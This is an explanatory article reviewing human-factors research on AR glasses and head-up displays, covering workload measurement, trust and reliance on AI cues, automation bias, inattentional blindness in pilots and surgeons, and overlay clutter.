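# Head-worn overlays and reliance on AI: workload, attention and trust

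## What are head-worn overlays, and how is trust in them measured?

A head-worn overlay is text or graphics that a computer adds to a person's view of the real world through glasses, a headset or a helmet display. Overlays originated in military aviation, and for most of their history they showed instrument readings such as airspeed, altitude and the horizon line. An AI system can now supply the content. It can name the building across the street, translate a menu or put an arrow on the next screw to turn, but it will sometimes be wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want to know whether people defer more readily to AI output when it appears over the scene in front of them than when it appears on a phone or monitor.

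### The devices

The oldest relative of these devices is the aircraft head-up display, a sheet of angled glass mounted between the pilot and the windscreen. A projector puts symbols on the glass, and the optics make them seem far away, so the pilot can read the airspeed without refocusing from the runway. The glass does not move with the pilot's head, which is one reason to be careful about applying cockpit results to head-worn overlays.

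A helmet display is worn on the head, so the image stays in view wherever the wearer looks. Crews of the US Army's Apache helicopter have used one since the 1980s, with a small lens in front of the right eye. Mixed-reality headsets, such as Microsoft's HoloLens and the Magic Leap, put see-through displays in front of both eyes and also track the room, so a graphic can stay attached to a table while the wearer walks round it. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 163 research papers in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*. They write that laboratories like these headsets because they give researchers access to cameras, depth sensors and, on some models, eye trackers, but that their weight, power needs and cost limit how closely a study done with them resembles everyday life in ordinary eyewear.

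AI smart glasses look much more like ordinary eyewear. They have a camera, microphones and speakers in the frame, and they connect to an AI model that mostly runs on a phone or in the cloud. Many have no display and answer only by voice. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve products released between September 2023 and June 2026, six of which have a display. It lists "spatial awareness", the ability to sense the layout of the surroundings, for three of those six.

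The Meta Ray-Ban Display, on sale since September 2025, is an example of the simpler sort. It starts at $799 and has a colour display of 600 by 600 pixels in the right lens. Meta says the display shows messages, AI answers to spoken questions, live captions and translations of conversation, calendar entries, and walking directions with a map. According to Meta's *Five benefits of AI glasses with in-lens display functionality*, wearers can ask what building they are looking at and get its name, a rating or a few facts. They can also see turn arrows, street names and the distance to the next turn while walking, and the steps of a repair one at a time, with simple diagrams. In autumn 2026 the glasses were on their way to five more markets, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support*.

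According to UploadVR's *Meta Ray-Ban Display Is Official & Includes Meta Neural Band For $800*, the glasses have a small display that only the right eye can see. It sits slightly right of centre and covers about 20 degrees of the view. UploadVR reserves the term "true AR glasses" for everyday eyewear that can place virtual objects in the real world, and includes Snap's Specs in that category.

Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026) presented Specs in June as a way to get AI help without looking down at a screen. They cost $2,195, work without a phone and have a 51-degree field of view (The Next Web, *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product*, 2026). The uses Snap advertises include walking directions and measuring spaces (California Insider, *Snap Launches $2,195 Augmented Reality Glasses*). The first pairs shipped to customers in the week of December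 3, 2026, and early reviews were mixed (Hutchinson, *Snap confirms initial shipments of Specs glasses*, 2026). New orders will not arrive until 2027, and buyers start with nearly 50 apps (Telecompaper, *Snap starts deliveries of Specs smart glasses*). Customers have had Specs for only days, so any judgement about how people rely on them must be based, for now, on experiments with other equipment.

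Power consumption is a large part of why these glasses took so long to arrive. Gao and colleagues report a battery life of 45 minutes for Snap's earlier Spectacles, compared with a typical nine hours for the Ray-Ban Meta, which has no display to power. The Next Web reports four hours for the new Specs. Gao and colleagues' survey also cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that yearly shipments of see-through display glasses will reach about four times their 2026 level by 2030.

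### Cues that stay on the world and cues that stay on the screen

Human-factors researchers have two terms for the difference between Meta's window and Snap's virtual objects, which matters for deference. A world-referenced cue stays on an object, or keeps pointing at it, as the head turns. For example, someone walking to a pharmacy might see an arrow that seems to lie on the pavement at the corner where they should turn. If they look away, the arrow drops out of view, but it is still on the corner when they look back.

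A screen-referenced cue keeps its place on the display wherever the head turns. If the same walker sees a small arrow and the words "100 feet to turn" at the edge of the lens, both stay there whether the walker looks at the bus, the sky or their shoes. The turn arrows on Meta's glasses are screen-referenced because the display is a small fixed window. Aircraft head-up displays use both kinds of cue, with an airspeed figure in a fixed place on the glass and a runway outline that lies over the real runway.

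With the screen-referenced arrow, the walker has to work out which corner the arrow refers to. This takes effort, but it also makes them look at the street, where they might notice that the nearest turning is a car park. The world-referenced arrow removes that effort, and perhaps also the walker's check of the street. This is the main reason to suspect that an overlay could change how much people defer to AI, though so far it is only a suspicion.

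Either sort of cue can serve as an AI annotation, a visible mark that an AI system attaches to the thing the mark is about. Examples include boxes, arrows, labels, highlights and confidence scores. Annotations are also common on ordinary screens, such as a box around a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and much of the evidence about how people judge annotations comes from those screens.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

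Meta promises visuals that stay clear "without breaking your focus". Researchers test such claims by measuring workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. They usually measure it with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988).

After finishing a task, the participant rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number is bad on all six. In the original version, the participant also picks which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, and the score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers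 skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, called "raw" TLX.

The two versions can give quite different scores. Suppose a participant rates mental demand 70, physical demand 10, temporal demand 60, performance 30, effort 55 and frustration 45. The raw score is 270 / 6 = 45. If the same person's choices give weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 3 and 1 in that order, the weighted score is 860 / 15, or about 57. So a raw score from one study is not comparable with a weighted score from another.

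A heavy headset raises physical demand and often frustration, and those ratings go into the same workload total as mental demand. An overlay could therefore make a task easier to think through and still leave the total unchanged, so the separate scales are worth checking where a study reports them. People also give these ratings after the task, based on how hard it felt, and they can feel at ease while missing things.

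### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on how operators use automated systems, distinguishes trust from reliance. They define trust as a person's attitude that the machine will help them reach their goal when they face uncertainty and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for advice means accepting or rejecting what the system suggests.

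Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. A courier who is running late may follow an arrow they doubt, because stopping to look at a map takes time. Another may think highly of the glasses but ignore them because they grew up in the neighbourhood. Trust and reliance therefore need separate measures. Researchers measure reliance by counting what people do, and trust mostly by asking them. A widely used trust questionnaire, from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (2000), has twelve statements, which people rate from one to seven.

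Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. They add that good trust should also be specific to a particular function at a particular moment. This matters for AI glasses because one assistant may translate menus very well and identify mushrooms badly. A wearer whose opinion of the glasses is accurate on average could still badly misjudge their ability to identify a mushroom, so useful calibration means matching trust to ability case by case.

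Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice in favour of something worse. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance: the person follows automated advice without adequately checking the evidence it rests on. (Someone can also check carefully and still be fooled, which is over-reliance without the bias.)

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and described two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a technician might close the valve that the overlay highlights, although the tag on the pipe carries a different number. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. On a building site, a wearer might walk towards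 an open trench because the overlay, which normally outlines hazards, missed it. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also found that complacency, the related habit of monitoring automation too little, occurs when other tasks compete for attention. People walking through traffic in smart glasses seem to be in that situation.

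### A worked example

An AI system gives 20 suggestions, of which 15 are right and 5 wrong. Its cue reliability, the share of suggestions that are correct, is 75%. Three rates describe what a user does with them:

- Agreement = suggestions accepted / all suggestions
- Over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions
- Under-reliance = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

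Ana accepts all 20. Ben accepts 12 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones. Carla accepts 8 of the right ones and all 5 wrong ones. (Assume that whoever rejects a right suggestion ends up with something worse.)

| User | Right accepted (of 15) | Wrong accepted (of 5) | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | 12 | 1 | 65% | 20% | 20% |
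| Carla | 8 | 5 | 65% | 100% | 47% |

Ben and Carla have the same agreement rate. Ben can mostly tell good suggestions from bad ones, while Carla has it nearly backwards. Agreement cannot separate them because it blends the other two rates. With reliability *r*, over-reliance *O* and under-reliance *U*,

agreement = *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)*O*.

For Ben that is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Many pairs of *O* and *U* give the same 0.65. Aiming for an agreement rate equal to the system's reliability does not help either, because someone who accepts 15 of the 20 may have accepted exactly the 15 right ones, or 10 right ones and all 5 wrong ones.

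Final accuracy can also hide differences in how people rely on the AI. Suppose every suggestion answers a yes-or-no question, so that rejecting it means giving the other answer. Ana, who accepts everything without checking, is then right 75% of the time and Ben 80%, a small gap for such different behaviour. If the AI improves until it is right 95% of the time and Ben's two error rates stay at 20%, Ben is still right 80% of the time, while Ana is right 95% of the time. Accepting everything can be a sensible policy with a very reliable system if the rare mistakes do little harm, but it is a terrible policy if one of them involves the wrong valve.

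People tend to check advice when checking takes little effort relative to what is at stake. An overlay could make checking more likely by putting the advice next to the evidence, or less likely by making the advice so easy to follow that looking at the evidence feels like extra work.

An experiment with few wrong suggestions gives only a coarse over-reliance rate. If there are five, each one accepted raises the rate by 20 percentage points. Accepting a suggestion is also weak evidence of reliance if the person would have made the same choice unaided. Experimenters can address this by asking for an answer before the advice appears and counting how many people switch, but that is awkward when the advice is an arrow already displayed over the scene.

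### Are these studies measuring trust at all?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way. In the typical experiment, researchers vary how trustworthy the AI system is and count how often people follow it, then may report the count as trust, reliance or both. The complaint is fair, so when a study finds that people "trust" an overlay more, the reader has to check whether it measured trust with a questionnaire or by whether participants followed the overlay's cues, such as arrows.

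Benk and Sokol argue more broadly that calibration makes sense only for well-defined problems. Somebody has to know which suggestions were correct, the standard of correctness must not change, and the options have to be fixed in advance. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks an AI tool for advice, takes the path it recommends as shorter, and is hurt in a storm because that path has no trees for shelter. The recommendation was correct, so by the usual formula the hiker's reliance on it was appropriate.

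They do not conclude that trust is irrelevant, and the formulas still work for narrow tasks. In an experiment where people look for a part in a box, the correct answer is known, so an over-reliance rate is meaningful. When a pair of glasses recommends a restaurant, there is usually no known correct answer, so the rate is undefined.

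## Do overlays make wearers miss what is in front of them?

To reject a wrong arrow, a wearer has to notice whatever shows that it is wrong, such as a one-way sign, the number on a pipe or a car coming round the corner. But people can look straight at something and not see it, and researchers found pilots doing this with head-up displays decades before anyone put AI in glasses. Meta and Snap nevertheless sell their glasses partly on the idea that an overlay helps wearers notice their surroundings, because they can look at the world instead of down at a phone.

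### Looking without noticing

People can fail to notice a fully visible but unexpected thing when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, which involved no overlay, viewers watched a short film and counted how often the players in white passed a basketball. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, thumped her chest and walked off after nine seconds. Half of the viewers missed her, according to the textbook chapter *Failures of Awareness*.

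Professionals also miss things in plain view. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. When researchers hid an image of a gorilla in a lung scan, more than half of the radiologists who missed it had looked directly at it.

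Hults and colleagues call an event "unexpected" only if participants had no warning that something might appear. People who are warned reserve a little attention for it, so the experiment then tests how well they divide their attention. Each participant can therefore be surprised only once, which is why so many of the numbers below come from small groups. Tests of memory and attention are fairly good predictors of how well people divide their attention, but they barely predict who will notice a complete surprise, so an employer could not use them to select wearers who would never miss one.

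In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management in Synthetic Vision Displays* (2009), the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Amy Alexander defined a related idea, attentional tunnelling, as keeping attention on one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected consequences of neglecting everything else. Peillard, Cunin and colleagues (2024) adopt this definition in *A Study on Improving Attention Redirection in Complex Systems*, but note that the field has not settled on one. It is hard to establish that attention stayed somewhere for longer than was optimal, because a pilot who glances at the runway every few seconds may be dividing attention sensibly and still miss something that happens once in ten thousand landings. Most experiments only count missed events, which are evidence of tunnelling but not proof.

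One explanation for why it doesn't help to put the symbols and the scene in the same line of sight is that attention selects objects rather than regions of space. The symbols on a head-up display share a colour and mostly hold their positions while the runway grows and slides behind them, so the visual system may group them as one object. Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir (2005), in *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling*, describe this grouping as the assumption that connects tunnelling in cockpits to theories of object-based attention. If this is right, a pilot reading the airspeed is attending to the symbols, and has to shift attention to see an aircraft directly behind the digits, even though their eyes don't move. The pilot may therefore not realise that they have stopped watching the runway, as they would if they had looked down at an instrument panel.

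### Pilots who did not see the runway

The classic experiment is by Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*. Eight airline pilots flew 18 landing approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments in a Boeing 727 simulator, in poor visibility, turbulence and wind shear. Without warning, an obstacle appeared on the runway. Two pilots never saw it when using the head-up display. On average, pilots took 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. But they followed the flight path more accurately with the display in every condition.

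Two pilots out of eight is too few for a reliable percentage, and the experimenters did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Twenty years later, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled every study they could find that had shown pilots equivalent information head-up and head-down. The head-up display was better for most tasks. One exception was noticing events during the final approach, where it was worse only when the events were entirely unexpected.

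Fadden and colleagues also found an advantage for conformal symbols, the cockpit version of world-referenced cues. The grouping explanation predicts this, because symbols that move with the scene are easier to see as part of it.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) collected 25 flight-simulation studies that reported how often pilots missed an unexpected event, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light.

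| Type of event | Missed with head-up display | Missed without |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 36% | 27% |
| Inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% |
| First surprise in the experiment | 37% | 48% |
| Later events | 40% | 28% |

Only the differences for outside events and for later events were statistically significant. Pilots with a head-up display missed more of what happened outside, but they did slightly better than pilots without one on first surprises, where the 2000 analysis would predict the greatest harm.

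A plausible reason for the reversal is that several of the studies without a head-up display gave pilots a "highway in the sky" instead, which shows the planned route as a path or tunnel in perspective. Pilots who have one look out of the window less. Wickens and colleagues also added up misses across different studies, so the two columns cover different pilots flying different simulators. The older analysis made like-for-like comparisons and is the better guide to what happens with complete surprises, though the nine-point gap for outside events is a reasonable rough estimate of how much a head-up display raises the miss rate.

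The highway in the sky had a much larger effect. Pilots missed 55% of completely surprising outside events with it and 33% without it. But *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), a companion analysis, reports that all ten studies of this display put it on the instrument panel, so the largest display effect in the aviation research did not come from an overlay.

The same goes for Wickens and Alexander's paper. Hults and colleagues cite it as evidence about head-mounted displays, but Wickens and colleagues describe the displays in that research as "compelling 3-D displays within the cockpit". The paper is good evidence that a vivid picture of where to go can hold a pilot's attention, but weak evidence that seeing through the picture makes things worse. A vivid picture is also not always harmful. Iani and Wickens (2004) tested 40 pilots in *Factors Affecting Task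 Management in Aviation*, and those with the more immersive tunnel display were more likely to detect a change in the weather.

Expectation had a larger effect than the head-up display on whether pilots missed outside events. Pilots missed half of the events that were the first surprise of the experiment but 23% of later ones, because they kept watch after being surprised once. The highway in the sky probably inflates the first figure somewhat.

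Wickens and colleagues' model of how people scan a cockpit fits this. It predicts that pilots look more often at places that stand out, where they expect something to happen, or where missing it would have serious consequences, and less often at places that take effort to look at. A head-up display reduces the effort of looking outside, but it doesn't make the pilot expect a truck on the runway. The model's predicted miss rates correlated at 0.73 with the observed rates, though across only six conditions. The model is less useful for overlays because it counts an event as missed only when the eyes fail to reach it within 7.5 seconds, so it can't represent a pilot who looks right at the truck and doesn't see it.

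### Aiming with the head

Military pilots aim a helmet display by turning their heads. In *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task*, Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues (2024) asked 18 Dutch military pilots to use the stick to keep a simulated aircraft's wings level while it rolled unpredictably. The pilots judged its tilt from a horizon line. At the same time, they moved their heads to keep a moving cross inside a circle, which was 30 degrees wide in the easy condition and 1.5 degrees wide in the hard one. A third condition had no aiming task.

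Aiming made the pilots worse at keeping the wings level, even with the large circle, which was so easy that they kept the cross inside it almost all the time. At one point in each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side. Six of the 18 pilots pushed the stick the wrong way at least once when they had no aiming to do, compared with 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one.

The researchers also added clutter by showing about 54 extra marks that looked much like the target. The clutter had no measurable effect on either task, although the pilots found it irritating. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the target stood out anyway because it moved differently from everything else. The result doesn't show that clutter is harmless to someone looking for an unmarked pedestrian.

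The experiment provides less evidence about whether overlays make wearers miss the real world than its title suggests. The pilots flew in simulated cloud with nothing outside to see, and even the horizon line was part of the overlay. A second task on the same display interfered with their flying. The researchers also projected the symbols onto a dome instead of using a real helmet display. Some of the wrong pushes may also have been simple confusion, because the pilots sometimes had to move their head one way and the stick the other.

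### The clip, the screw and the swab

Experiments in surgery test this more directly, because some compared a group using the overlay with a group given similar guidance on a separate screen. Hults and colleagues reviewed four experiments in which surgeons, trainees or students worked on a model, or watched a video of an operation, while something unexpected was in view. In most of them, the overlay appeared on the picture from an endoscope, a small camera inside the body, so the setup was still quite different from wearing glasses.

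| Experiment | Unexpected object | Group | Noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, 2013 | Screw or displaced optic nerve | No overlay | 12 of 17 |
| | | Overlay | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2014 | Screw | Guidance on second monitor | 15 of 25 |
| | | Overlay | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus | Surgical clip | No guidance | 9 of 10 |
| | | Guidance on separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| | | Solid overlay | 2 of 10 |
| | | Wire-mesh overlay | 4 of 10 |
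| | | See-through overlay, shown on demand | 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab at edge of picture | No overlay | 7 of 24 |
| | | Wireframe overlay | 7 of 24 |
| | | Solid overlay | 5 of 25 |

In Dixon's 2013 study, surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope more accurately when the outlines of arteries and nerves appeared over the picture, but only one in 15 of them noticed a loose screw or an optic nerve that was out of place. The group without the overlay had no guidance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of guidance from the effect of an overlay.

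Marcus's experiment can separate, at least roughly, the effect of overlays from the effect of guidance in general. Medical students and junior doctors used a probe in a model head to look for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, while a stray surgical clip was in view. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip, compared with 10 of the 30 who had overlays and 4 of the 10 whose guidance was on a separate screen, with nothing drawn over the scene. If overlays caused people to miss the clip, the separate-screen group should have noticed it about as often as the unguided group.

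Following guidance seems to use up attention wherever the guidance appears. But every kind of guidance also made people faster, so the unguided group may just have spent longer looking at the model and had more time to come across the clip. That explanation doesn't depend on where the guidance appears either.

That does not fully rule out the overlay as a cause. People with a separate screen miss things partly because they look away. An overlay is supposed to prevent that, but in Marcus's experiment it evidently didn't. Groups of ten are also too small to exclude a fairly large difference between overlays and screens.

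Dixon's 2014 experiment is the better test of the overlay itself, because both groups had the same navigation information. Fifteen of 25 surgeons noticed the screw when the information was on a second monitor, and eight of 25 did when it was on top of the picture. If placement made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Almost nobody in either group noticed the displaced nerve. The screw result is weak evidence that the overlay adds to the problem, and the experiment needs to be repeated with more surgeons.

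In Hughes-Hallett's experiment, 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video. The overlay made no real difference to what they noticed, but the task did. Only 3 of the 39 participants who counted the movements of two instruments noticed a swab in the video, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. About nine in ten people in either condition saw a suture in the middle of the picture.

The measurements have serious weaknesses. Hults and colleagues point out that three of the four experiments contained two unexpected objects, and someone who has spotted one knows there could be another. Dixon's papers don't specify which of four increasingly pointed questions was the main test of noticing, and the answers varied with the question. Marcus's paper says only that participants were "prompted".

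### Words on Google Glass

*Through the Google Glass* (Lewis and Neider, 2016) tested something closer to everyday use with Google Glass, an early pair of smart glasses with a small display in front of one eye. In five experiments, a total of 363 people searched a monitor for a letter T lying on its side among dozens of Ls and reported which way it pointed. Some also wore Glass, which showed a single word for two seconds during each search, but the word never helped with the task.

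In the first experiment, people took an average of 5.4 seconds without Glass, 5.5 seconds with a blank Glass and 5.8 seconds with words they had been told to ignore. The difference between no Glass and a blank one was not significant, so the frame and the glass in front of the eye did not explain the slowdown. People did not make more mistakes. In a surprise memory test, they recognised the words at better than chance, including those who had been told to ignore them.

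The other four experiments tested ways the effect might go away:

- When people knew about the memory test and heard that the words might be useful, they slowed down further, to 6.0 seconds.
- Showing the word up to half a second before or after the search began did not remove the delay overall.
- Making the T red, so that it jumped out from the Ls, cut the search to about 0.9 seconds, and words raised that to 1.1.
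- Keeping a row of symbols on the display between words, so that nothing popped up out of a blank, made no difference.

Across all five, words added about 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to the search. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second. But Lewis and Neider measured how long searches took, not whether wearers missed unexpected events. Their results show that words on Glass are hard to ignore, but they never put the same words on a phone or on the monitor, so it is unclear whether words there would be any easier to ignore.

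### Is it the content or the task?

Two studies of augmented reality on handheld devices seem to contradict this. Researchers timed how quickly people reacted to events while viewing virtual content, with or without a task attached to it. The content alone did not significantly slow their reactions, but adding a task did.

Yet the people told to ignore the words on Glass slowed down anyway, even though they had no task involving the words. One possible explanation for the different results is that literate adults read almost automatically, so words may distract them whatever the instructions, while pictures may not. The devices also differ, since people can lower a handheld screen but a word on a lens follows the head. The search task may matter too, because finding one T among dozens of Ls takes nearly all of a person's attention, so even a small distraction measurably slows the search.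 Testing words on the handheld device and pictures on the glasses would help to explain the difference.

The dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* varied how difficult one task was and how compelling its display was while participants juggled several tasks on a computer. Difficulty had the stronger influence on how much participants neglected the other tasks. Performance on the competing task and the response to a rare event at the end were both worst when the task was difficult and its display was compelling.

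Whether the display covers one eye or both does appear to matter by itself. Kitamura, Kinosada and Shinohara (2019), in *Monocular Presentation Attenuates Change Blindness During the Use of Augmented Reality*, showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, while a see-through mirror laid a grey rectangle over the picture at each switch. When both eyes saw the rectangle, people needed more alternations to find the change, especially if the rectangle was bright. When only one eye saw it, they did about as well as people who saw no rectangle.

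That result is mildly encouraging for one-eye displays such as Meta's. But Kitamura and colleagues used a blank rectangle, with nothing to read, and their participants were deliberately looking for the change. Text on Google Glass, which also shows its image to one eye, still slowed people down.

### When the overlay points at the event

An overlay can also help wearers notice an event. Peillard and colleagues had 18 people wear a Magic Leap 2 headset in front of a large touchscreen. Most of the work was in the middle of the screen, where simulated drones repeatedly needed attention. Occasionally an alert lit up in one of the four corners, and the participant had five seconds to press it.

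Without cues, people missed 28.1% of the alerts. They missed 12.0% with a small map at the side of the view that showed which corner was active, and 9.8% with a red line leading from the centre of the view to the alert. Responses were also fastest with the line, averaging 2.5 seconds, compared with 3.5 without cues. People neglected the drones about equally often in all three conditions. Everyone wore the headset throughout, so the comparison measures the effect of the cues separately from the burden of the device.

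These alerts were expected, since each ten-minute run contained about a hundred of them, and the cue system had the exact location of each one. Peillard and colleagues included no unmarked events, so the experiment cannot show whether following the line made people less likely to notice anything else. Experiments on AI cueing have found such misses, which are part of the question of how people respond to wrong cues.

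### The display, the task or the expectation?

Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, reviewed evidence for four sources of tunnelling: the head-up location of a display, compelling 3-D pictures, dealing with a fault, and complacency about automation. The last two can occur without an overlay. This fits the experiments above, in which the display is the weakest of the three suspected causes.

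Expectation probably has the strongest effect on whether wearers miss what is in front of them. In the flight simulators, the miss rates for first and later surprises differed by 27 percentage points, about three times the difference between flying with and without a head-up display. The task comes next, and the clearest examples are the surgeons who were counting and the pilots who were aiming. Showing the information over the scene may well also make wearers miss more, but the evidence is one surgical experiment with a borderline result and a set of cockpit studies that don't fully agree.

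With AI glasses, though, the display will often both give wearers a task and influence what they expect to see. Text may appear for them to read while they are crossing a road. After a month of correct hazard outlines, they may be completely surprised by a cyclist the glasses haven't outlined. Warnings might partly counter these effects. Hooey and colleagues recommend reminding pilots of the kinds of events that could occur, and the equivalent for glasses would be telling wearers what the system does not detect. None of the experiments described here tested this on people walking through real traffic.

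## When does an overlay save mental effort, and when does it add to it?

Someone assembling a wardrobe from instructions on a tablet has to find the current step, remember that the dowel goes into the second hole from the left, then look back at the panel and work out which end is the left now that the panel is upside down. An overlay arrow pointing to the hole removes nearly all of this work. But the arrow also adds to what is in front of the panel, and if the overlay includes a parts list and a progress bar, the person may not see that the panel is cracked.

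An overlay reduces the effort of looking away and, if its cues are world-referenced, the effort of matching a drawing or map to the scene. But it also adds clutter, meaning that the extra marks make things harder to see or find. Human-factors researchers call this the scan-clutter trade-off. An overlay is more likely to be worth the clutter if the alternative display is far away, the overlay contains little, and the task needs both the overlay and the scene.

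### How much effort is a look?

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Information Access Effort*, define information access effort as the mental or physical effort of moving attention between information in two places. It depends on the angle between those places. Within about 3 degrees, people can take in both without moving their eyes. Up to about 20 or 25 degrees, they only need to move their eyes, and beyond that they have to turn their head or body. Effort should therefore rise slowly with the angle at first and then more steeply.

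People try to avoid even small amounts of effort to get information. Warden and colleagues cite a simulated programming task in which people relied on their imperfect memory when a mouse click or an eye movement would have given them the right information. A driver who checks the mirror but not the blind spot before changing lanes saves effort in the same way.

To measure the effect of distance in a headset, the researchers had 26 students wear a HoloLens 2 and look at the left edge of a virtual screen. A two-digit number then appeared 2, 16, 32 or 50 degrees to the right. At 50 degrees, it was outside the headset's field of view until they turned their heads. In one task, they said whether the number was above or below 45. In the other, they calculated the difference between it and an earlier number.

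Distance had no significant overall effect on speed or accuracy in either task. Errors did rise between 2 and 16 degrees, where people mostly moved only their eyes, but not beyond 16 degrees. Warden and colleagues think errors stopped rising because people turned their heads towards the more distant numbers and so saw them sharply. They suggest that people avoid turning their heads because of the physical effort, since turning seems to take almost no extra time.

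That is good news for designers who want to put information off to the side. But the students had to look at the number to do the task, so the experiment measured the effort of a required look. It didn't test whether people skip an optional one, which is the driver's mistake. Getting a phone out of a pocket also takes much more effort than turning the head, so these results don't show how much effort glasses save compared with a phone.

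### What clutter costs in a headset

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, tested whether the clutter from an overlay adds effort. They analysed the results of 49 students who wore a HoloLens 2 and saw two virtual pictures, a landscape from Google Street View and a simple map. In half of the trials, the map had a transparent background and appeared about 32 centimetres in front of the landscape. In the other half, the pictures were side by side. Each question was about only one of the pictures. For example, students had to say whether there was an enemy tank in the landscape, or whether one mountain on the map was higher than another.

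The researchers measured clutter with a computer model of "feature congestion", which scores how much colour, brightness and line orientation vary across a picture. A new object hardly stands out in a high-scoring picture because there is already so much variety. The least cluttered maps had about 4 icons and the most cluttered about 22.

Students averaged 7.90 seconds per answer with the overlay and 7.45 seconds with the pictures side by side, so the overlay slowed them by about 6%. The overall error rate was about the same, but the overlay led to more mistakes about the landscape and fewer about the map. The increase was half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and the decrease was slightly smaller. Within the overlay trials, answers tended to be slower and less accurate when either picture was more cluttered.

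Warden and colleagues think this happened because people give priority to whatever seems closer to them, which here was the map. In support, they report that clutter on the map slowed searches of the landscape more than it slowed answers to questions about the map. This evidence is weak. The difference was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. In the landscape searches, a cluttered map also always came with a cluttered landscape, so it is unclear which slowed the students down.

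The paper's own results also contradict the statement in its discussion that the headset "eliminated any speed or accuracy cost of overlay clutter". The 0.45-second delay is nearly the same as the half-second the group had found on an ordinary monitor. The headset did better on errors, plausibly because the difference in depth helped people separate the two pictures. But part of that improvement came from the side-by-side pictures causing more errors in the headset than on the monitor.

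Clutter may slow people by more than half a second in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure that the map never covered a target. But the experiment also gave the overlay little chance to help. The centres of the side-by-side pictures were only about 24 degrees apart, so the overlay saved little looking back and forth, and no question required both pictures.

Whether an overlay helps depends largely on whether the task requires information from both the display and the scene. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) combined 82 results from 17 studies of overlays and separate displays. When people had to combine information from both sources, overlays made them faster without making them less accurate. Separate displays made people more accurate when they had to concentrate on only one source.

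Following an arrow to a screw is a task of the first kind. Watching for a forklift while the glasses show tomorrow's meetings is a task of the second kind, and the overlay can only get in the way. When a cue helps, it can save far more than half a second. NUILab, a research group at Colorado State University that took part in this work, reports that when the guidance was correct, a line directing people's gaze saved 7.47 seconds as they searched all around themselves for several targets.

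### When the safer display feels harder

Making the overlay more transparent is an obvious remedy for clutter. Cardenas (2026) tested this in *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance* with 30 people who steered a speedboat between islands in virtual reality. A simulated head-worn display showed a small map, the boat's speed, the distance to the target and a compass. The cluttered version added four unneeded items, including a weather icon and the battery level. The symbols were either opaque or half transparent.

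With the opaque display, doubling the number of items nearly doubled how often people came within eight metres of an island or floating hazard. With the transparent display, the extra items did not increase these close approaches. But people took longer to finish with it and rated it more mentally demanding on the NASA-TLX, probably because the map was harder to read.

People therefore rated the opaque display as easier even though it was the one on which clutter made them less safe. Someone choosing between the two by workload ratings alone would pick the wrong one, at least when the display is cluttered and the waters are full of rocks.

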